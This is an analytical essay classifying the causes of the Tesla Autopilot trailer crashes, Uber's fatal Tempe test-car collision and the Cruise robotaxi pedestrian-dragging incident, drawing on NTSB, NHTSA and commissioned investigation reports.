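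In September 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo build in safeguards limiting their systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so but would act if it found a defect trend.

The recommendation was technically feasible because cars could already look up their location and the type of road. Tesla's software already rated State Road 24, where the Williston driver had used Autopilot earlier in his trip, as "non-preferred" because it had no central divider, and limited the car there to 5 mph above the speed limit. But it rated US-27A, where he died, as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph. A lockout based on this rating would have let Autopilot run on US-27A. To prevent that, the lockout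 would have had to depend on whether traffic could cross the road rather than whether the road had a divider.

Tesla's descriptions of the intended roads were inconsistent. The Delray Beach report and the NTSB's report on a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, both list areas without cross traffic among Autopilot's intended conditions, but the first specifies limited-access highways and the second specifies highways with a centre divider. The manual in use at the time of the Williston crash said in one place that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads". NTSB board member Christopher Hart remarked that US-27A is arguably a highway and that very few owners read the manual.

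### Tesla's answer

Tesla did not formally respond to the recommendation, but during the Mountain View investigation it argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

There are good arguments against locking Autopilot out of roads it was not designed for. The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for watching the road, and at both Florida sites an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time. Both truck drivers had also failed to yield. Ordinary cruise control does not brake for crossing trucks either, and nobody expects it to switch itself off on a road with driveways. A lockout would also take the system away from attentive drivers on every excluded road. The NTSB had no figures showing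 that Autopilot raised the crash rate on such roads, so it asked NHTSA to collect mileage data.

But the argument depends on drivers staying attentive, and decades of research have found that people are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails. The NTSB concluded that by relying on drivers' constant attention and good judgement, Tesla had created "a system designed to fail". The comparison with cruise control is also imperfect, because drivers using cruise control still have to steer, which keeps most of them looking at the road. Tesla's reading of the SAE standard is questionable, since the standard describes the ODD of a Level 2 system as limited. The other five manufacturers all told the NTSB what steps they were taking.

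The Delray Beach crash is the NTSB's best evidence for restricting the roads where the system can be used. Better monitoring of the driver's hands would probably not have helped, because the car had gone only 7.7 seconds without detecting them, and even the European rules of the time allowed 15 seconds before the first warning. A road restriction would have left the driver steering, without having to catch a short lapse. He might still have missed the truck, but he would have had more reason to look ahead.

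The NTSB's remedy would not have covered every crash, however. Two of the four Autopilot crashes the agency investigated between 2016 and 2019 happened on freeways. One, in Culver City, California, involved a parked fire truck. In the other, in Mountain View, a Model X steered out of its lane and into a damaged crash barrier at 71 mph because the vision software had misjudged the lane. Faded markings may have put that stretch outside Autopilot's intended conditions, but a rule based on road type would still have allowed Autopilot there.

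### From parked fire trucks to a recall

In January 2018, a Model S on Autopilot was following another car on a freeway in Culver City. A fire truck was stopped diagonally across their lane with its emergency lights on. The car in front changed lanes, and the Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph, though nobody was hurt. The collision warning sounded about half a second before impact, and the emergency brakes did not activate.

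This crash looks much more like a performance failure than the Florida crashes do. No traffic was crossing, and the NTSB describes Tesla's collision avoidance as designed to detect slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. It is not publicly known whether Tesla had a firm requirement covering a truck parked at an angle that came into view at short range.

NHTSA opened a new Autopilot investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It later widened the inquiry to examine whether Autopilot kept drivers engaged. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency raised its concerns with Tesla in meetings from October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall that December. The recall covered every model Tesla had produced with Autopilot, about two million cars. NHTSA quotes Tesla's description of the defect,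 that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA reached a similar conclusion when it closed the investigation in April 2024. It called the mismatch between drivers' expectations and the system's abilities a "critical safety gap" (The Washington Times, 2024).

The software update added checks when a driver engaged Autosteer, used it outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. According to Teslarati, it also suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they were repeatedly inattentive. The update therefore supervised drivers more closely on the roads that worried the NTSB, but did not stop them from using Autopilot there.

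The recall may not have worked. NHTSA opened a query into it on the same day that the agency closed its investigation. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 cars had crashed after receiving the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, warnings began no sooner or later with the new software than with the old. Nearly all the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure whether the update worked. NHTSA does not appear to have announced the outcome of its query.

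### The Florida verdict

In 2025, a jury considered much the same dispute over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, less than two months after the Delray Beach crash, a Model S on Autopilot drove through a T-junction there and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver had reached down for a dropped phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

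In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. Like the NTSB, the plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for. The verdict is limited evidence about which requirement engineers should have written, because the jury's task was to apportion fault. The accelerator further complicates the case, since pressing it can override Autopilot. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found this had happened in a more recent fatal crash in Texas, where the driver of a Model 3 fully pressed the pedal and the car drove into a house.

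### The newer system

Tesla's newer product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is still driver assistance, but Tesla designed it for city streets as well as highways, including stopping for signals and giving way at junctions. If FSD drove under a crossing trailer, Tesla could not cite the exclusion that applied to Autopilot.

The most advanced of NHTSA's several inquiries into FSD in 2026 concerned poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detection software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded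 the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars.

Whether these were performance failures or gaps in the requirements depends on which kinds of obscured view Tesla had required the software to detect. NHTSA came close to asking this in a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which tells Tesla to list the conditions the system can and cannot recognise and to hand over material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

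A second inquiry concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. When it opened in October 2025, it covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). A system built for city streets almost certainly had a requirement to stop at red lights, so most of these violations were probably performance failures rather than gaps in the requirements. Electrek reported that NHTSA was also examining how Tesla reports crashes.

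Fatal crashes continued through 2026. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 in New Jersey that ran the sign with its driver assistance on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths in November and notes that the federal records are redacted. When public records show only that "Autopilot or FSD" was engaged, outsiders cannot tell whether the system was meant to handle cross traffic, so they cannot classify the crash.

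### Classifying the two trailer crashes

The evidence on the Williston and Delray Beach crashes is unusually good because the manual and the software's rules for switching on are both public. These documents show that engineers had considered crossing vehicles and left braking for them to the driver, which rules out the popular explanation that nobody had imagined the situation. No requirement called for the emergency braking to act on a crossing truck, so it did not violate one by failing to stop.

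The most specific rules on where Autopilot could run were in its software, and they let drivers activate it on both US-27A and US 441. If the NTSB is right that this was unsafe, both crashes should be classified under a wrong requirement. The NTSB's statement that a safeguard was absent describes the same fault in more detail. By the time of the Delray Beach crash in 2019, Tesla had known about the Williston crash for almost three years and had received the recommendation, so allowing Autopilot there was a deliberate choice.

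A rule to brake for crossing trucks would not have helped at Williston, where the car never detected the truck, and might have done little at Delray Beach, where the camera tracked the truck there only intermittently. A rule against using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would have kept it off in both places and needed no new sensors. Tesla's remedies addressed driver attention, which suggests a different cause, but a company's choice of remedy is weak evidence of the cause.

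The remaining disagreement is over what counts as safe. If a driver-assistance system is safe whenever an attentive driver could prevent the crash, Tesla's rules were acceptable and the two car drivers failed to supervise the system. If it must also be safe with drivers who will predictably stop watching the road, the rules were wrong from the start. The second standard is more convincing, particularly for Delray Beach, because Tesla already knew of a driver who had stopped watching on this kind of road and died.

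## Why did Uber's test car not expect a pedestrian outside a crosswalk?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue away from any crosswalk. The car had an automated driving system that Uber had designed for mapped routes. The system was still in development, so an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software predicted only in the last moments that she would enter the car's lane.

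NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the crash investigation, states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Jaywalking means crossing a road illegally away from a crosswalk. This is perhaps the clearest case of crash investigators naming a situation that a design left out. But the omission explains less of the crash than the quotation suggests, because the software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian.

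### How the software predicted movement

According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted a Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar and cameras. The software labeled each detected object a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, a record of where it had been, and its goal, where it was assumed to be heading. The goal depended on the object's label. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.

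The software did not assign a goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross by extending their observed movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, because it stopped using an object's earlier history whenever the object's label changed.

### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand kerb. The car's data show how the labels and predictions changed:

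| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
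| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

After most label changes, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object that had just appeared. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assigned her the wrong goal. It labelled her a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. At the average pace her positions imply, she walked nearly 2 metres sideways in that time, yet the software kept predicting that she would travel up the left lane. Keeping her history across label changes might therefore not have been enough unless the software also assigned her a better goal.

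At 1.5 seconds, she was partly in the car's lane. The software assumed she was stationary and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer around her as planned. It had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a right turn.

A correct prediction could have prevented the crash even if it had come quite late. The car was roughly 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, and by a rough calculation it needed about 42 metres to stop within the braking limits Uber had set.

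### Would a jaywalking goal have been enough?

The NTSB gives three reasons why the software failed to predict Herzberg's path. It did not identify her as a pedestrian, it did not use tracking history from before a change of label, and it could not assign a goal of jaywalking. Adding a jaywalking goal for pedestrians alone would probably not have prevented the collision, although popular accounts concentrate on the missing goal. Goals depended on labels, and the software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", so the goal would not have applied to her. If it had steadily labelled her a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her movement, even without the goal.

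One passage in the final report attributes the system's mislabelling of the pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. The report's description of the design does not explain why a crosswalk would affect labelling, and its later analysis attributes the mislabelling to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

The prediction therefore failed for several kinds of reasons. Mislabelling a person whom the sensors had detected looks like a performance failure, although Uber's requirements for labelling are not public. Dropping the tracking history was a design choice, and if Uber's engineers had written it down, it was a wrong requirement. The missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks is closest to a specification gap, but the software had a fallback for them.

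The case for a missing requirement is stronger if the requirement is broader, such as one to give way to anything moving towards the car's lane, whatever its label. That would have covered Herzberg, and to meet it the system would have had to keep its record of her movement every time it changed her label.

Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained its test operators to watch for them, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers on the road, "routinely" according to one passage of the final report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections, away from crosswalks. In practice Uber left jaywalkers largely to the operator, much as Tesla left crossing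 trucks to the driver. The documents don't show whether Uber's engineers had decided this or had never dealt with jaywalking in the software.

### The delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to suppress braking for the first second of an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The operator could take over during the delay, but got no alert when it began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

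After the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. This happened in Tempe, where the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact and the operator took the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

These rules covered the situation, but if the NTSB is right, one of them was wrong. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph, mainly because the limits let the braking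 build up only slowly.

### The safeguards that failed or were switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

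Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The braking began only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed the sensors worked ideally. The real car was also going slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which the pedestrian function was meant to work. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

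The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, their reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. In autumn 2017 it also cut the crew of each test car from two to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators per car.

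The NTSB found that these decisions stemmed from an inadequate safety culture. The division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager for the risks of testing on public roads. It did have a technical system safety team, but no separate division for operational safety, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it attributed to the company's safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against operators becoming complacent. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

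That statement does not mention the missing jaywalking goal. One of the 19 findings covers it indirectly, that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known types of limitations, including its failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The NTSB reasoned that software in development will make mistakes, so a company testing it on public roads needs other safeguards for when it does.

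Later accounts often rank the causes differently. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) calls the failure to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks the "major culprit". Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) emphasises obvious programming missteps. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) incorrectly states that the NTSB ranked safety culture as the most likely cause.

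Marc Green's critique of the NTSB's report also objects to how it ranked the causes. He argues that the operator would inevitably lose vigilance after so many uneventful trips around the same route, so it was inexplicable to make her the probable cause and Uber only a contributor. The NTSB's own evidence supports part of this argument, since the agency called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But Uber's policy banned phones, and streaming a show throughout the trip is much more than a lapse of attention. *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2021) sorts the risks behind the crash into five domains (structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural) rather than choosing a single culprit.

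The courts did not settle how much responsibility Uber bore. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and that prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, which Ryan and colleagues regard as a missed opportunity to test questions of civil liability.

The missing requirement is best seen as one of several causes, not the main one. An attentive operator or a correct prediction would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's braking system might well have done so. Which cause ranks first depends partly on the question being asked. The NTSB concentrated on supervision because it was asking how to test unfinished software safely. In a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat, the same faults in prediction and braking would matter much more.

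### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, its software could assign jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal and kept an object's history when it changed the object's label. Uber had removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. It had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on.

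Uber put two people in each car again, added a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away, and set up a separate safety department. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but at that point it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, which is much easier than driving at 45 mph.

Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It told investigators that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The labelling, the goals, the use of history and the braking rules had all changed together, so the simulation doesn't show which change was decisive.

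In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora Innovation, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and took a stake in the buyer.

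## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian after stopping?

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had run driverless rides in the city since 2021. The car was empty, so nobody on board could intervene.

Cruise had specified what its cars should do after a collision, although commentators often say it had not. The car carried out one of the specified manoeuvres, pulling over out of traffic. But nothing in the published documents required the car to locate the pedestrian before it moved. This omission caused harm because the software had also misjudged where the car had hit her and which lane the car was in.

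Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and submitted in a single filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its report blacks out many passages, including the tables of collision responses. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants and objects that the redactions hide even the number of cameras. The main independent analysis is Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which merges the timelines of the two reports. Koopman advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

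### Two collisions in three seconds

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both drove across Market Street. A pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver then fled.

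Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the Cruise car's data and video. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, and detects her only intermittently from here on |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
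| −0.3 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
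| 5.8 | The software responds to mismatched wheel speeds by starting to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the event. Koopman notes that this puts the event among the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers.

### Could the car have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would have needed about another second to stop.

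Koopman disagrees with Exponent's conclusion about the robotaxi, using Exponent's own stopping calculation. A brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian landed in the lane, would have prevented any contact. No real system reacts instantly, so this doesn't show that the robotaxi could have avoided her once she had landed. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed. If the robotaxi had begun braking hard at any point in that time, it would have stopped short of her, which is difficult to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion.

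About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its software had enough information to react, because its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software considered only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's own path. If Cruise had no requirement to respond to a crash between other road users, that omission was a specification gap, and a more convincing one than anything in the robotaxi's later behaviour.

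Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph as it approached the crosswalk, while the pedestrian was still in its lane. It sped up because a learned model had predicted that she would be clear in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. She did leave the lane as predicted, but the extra speed left the car less time to respond to anything unexpected.

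Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect them to anticipate such situations. Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report reproduce messages in which two employees called regulators' questions about them "insane" hypotheticals. Koopman responds that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

### Stopping in place or pulling over

Cruise's collision detection subsystem was designed to detect collisions and select the car's response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others.

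According to Exponent, the subsystem separated motor vehicles and other large objects from everything else the car might hit. It treated everything in the second group, including objects the software had not identified, as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It also placed the impact at the front, rear, left or right of the car and ranked severity by the likelihood of injury. In this case the software inferred a side impact, which triggered an outermost lane stop, a milder response in which the car moves to the lane nearest the edge of the road before stopping. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The rules for other combinations are not public.

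Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. A car stopped in a live lane blocks traffic, possibly including an ambulance, and another vehicle may hit it. Human drivers pull over after a minor collision for the same reasons. Cruise's cars had also drawn heavy criticism for stalling in traffic and obstructing emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure could have led designers to favour quick pullovers, although he has no direct evidence that it did.

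Regulators have asked for much the same behaviour. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the driving system to aim to stop the vehicle after an accident and then manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle should come to a standstill "in the safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. The rules also give the highest priority to protecting human life, but their provision on accidents does not mention checking for a person under the vehicle.

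The term "minimal risk condition" can mislead. Koopman points out that SAE's definition doesn't require the risk to be the lowest possible, or the manoeuvre used to reach that condition to be safe. In San Francisco, leaving the lane might have lowered the risk of another collision, but it greatly increased the danger to the pedestrian the car had already hit.

### Why the software inferred a side impact

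To work out where the car had been hit, the subsystem looked up the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was lying so close to the front that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car rather than in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

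The pedestrian's label did not affect this decision, because the subsystem treated every object as a person unless it was large or a vehicle. Exponent therefore ruled out the intermittent labelling as a cause of the dragging. According to Luu's notes, Cruise's chief legal officer wrote that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was mainly concerned that the car had not distinguished a person from another object underneath it. The relevant error, however, was that the software got her position wrong. In the Uber crash, by contrast, the labels determined which movements the software could predict.

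Other sensor data could have revealed where she was. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes activated when the wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated while the car dragged her. The software did not infer from any of this that a person was under the car.

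The software instead stopped the car because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and it took this for a fault in the car. Luu's notes describe the suspected fault as a failed wheel speed sensor. Without this misdiagnosis, the car could have kept going for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to stop.

### The lane the car was already in

Even after inferring a side impact, the software should have kept the car where it was. An outermost lane stop requires the car to be in the outermost lane, and the car had already stopped there. But Cruise's map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software treated the location as unsuitable and drove the car on to find another.

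Exponent calls the software's mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. Cruise wrote in its public summary of the findings that the map error was "not a leading cause". But by Exponent's description, the car moved only because both errors occurred. If the software had located the impact correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. If the map had been correct, the car would already have met the location requirement for the milder response and would not have moved.

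The missing check on the pedestrian's whereabouts was not enough on its own to cause the dragging either, because without the two errors, Cruise's rules would have kept the car still whether or not it had located her. As far as the unredacted text shows, correcting any one of the three weaknesses would probably have prevented the dragging.

The missing check is still the most important of the three for safety, because maps will always contain some mistakes and a car's sensors will always have trouble detecting what is directly in front of it or underneath. A rule against moving until a person or the system had located the struck pedestrian would have kept the car stopped despite both errors, as long as the software treated an unknown location as a reason to stay.

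Such a check would also matter in collisions where the software makes no mistake. A cyclist who hits the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels, so even a correctly identified side impact does not show that the space under the car is clear.

### Was post-collision behaviour unspecified?

Behaviour after a crash was a recognised design problem well before 2023. NHTSA's voluntary guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, had listed it among 12 safety elements for developers to consider. Cruise had also specified how its cars should behave after a crash. It had a subsystem for detecting collisions, a severity scale, at least two responses, and documents justifying where a car could pull over.

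Cruise's staff recognised the manoeuvre as intended behaviour the next morning, while preparing to brief NHTSA. Notes from the meeting, which Luu transcribed, record the explanation given by the company's director of systems integrity: "Detected as a minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover". Quinn Emanuel attributes the "minor" rating to Cruise's remote assistance staff, but the car had begun to pull over before they connected, so the software must have selected the milder response without them.

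The documents support two classifications, depending on the rule. The car had a frontal collision with a person, after which Cruise's rules required it to remain stationary. That requirement was sound but the car did not meet it, so this was a performance failure. The rule for side impacts was a wrong requirement. It covered the situation but permitted unsafe behaviour, because it allowed the car to drive off after hitting a presumed person without establishing where that person was.

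Cruise had written a rule for what the software detected, which was contact with a presumed person and an uncertain position. An analyst could still call the absent check a specification gap by describing the situation as "a person trapped under the car", but the software had no such category.

The counterfactual test also supports blaming the rule. Requiring the car to wait for remote staff after any collision with a presumed person would not have required better sensors or networks, because the software already presumed that it had hit a person, and remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact. Koopman recommends such a brief wait, despite public pressure to keep roads clear. It would have caused little disruption, since Cruise's cars seldom hit people. It is less certain that the staff would have made the right decision, but one of them later reported seeing and hearing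 the bumps as the car moved.

The missing condition was easy to recognize. Before the briefing on 3 October, NHTSA asked Cruise whether the car or a remote assistant could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. During the meeting, somebody said that the last thing anyone would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether the speaker was from Cruise or NHTSA, but in their accounts the other side agreed. A rule against moving in that situation is easier to state in hindsight, but Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

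Koopman wants a stricter condition than a short wait. He thinks the system should know unambiguously where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be under the car, before the car moves at all. He also objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison. Exponent compares the car with a human driver to excuse the first impact, although the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. But it explains the dragging, where the human comparison is unfavourable, by the limits of the car's tracking.

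Industry guidance specific to this problem came later, in March 2025, when SAE International published a best practice that divides a crash into five stages and recommends how developers should design and evaluate a driverless car's decisions immediately after impact. International rule-makers have continued to consider whether a car should move or stay put after a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to clarify that a car may sometimes have to move before anyone can verify that its driving system still works. That exception concerns the condition of the car, and a developer would still have to decide how to protect a person beneath it.

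### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. Cruise said that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the car could pull over when "a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, which Cruise said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

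The filing doesn't explain how the update achieved this. Engineers could have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, which would correct a performance failure, or programmed the car to remain stopped after more kinds of collision, which would correct the rule. The official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". Neither document mentions the map error.

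After three weeks of simulations and searches through past driving data, Cruise calculated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had reportedly called the event an "edge case" on 3 October. That day, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of pedestrians near or under a car, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it.

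Whether such an event is rare depends on the size of the fleet. If each of the 950 systems had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have covered about 35 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rate, it would have had between one such collision every three years and three or four a year. That is frequent enough to justify a specific requirement, especially for a company that planned to expand.

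### Suspension, penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the pullover and the dragging at their first meeting. The DMV also said the pullover had probably worsened the pedestrian's injuries, according to Anchorage Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023). Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere.

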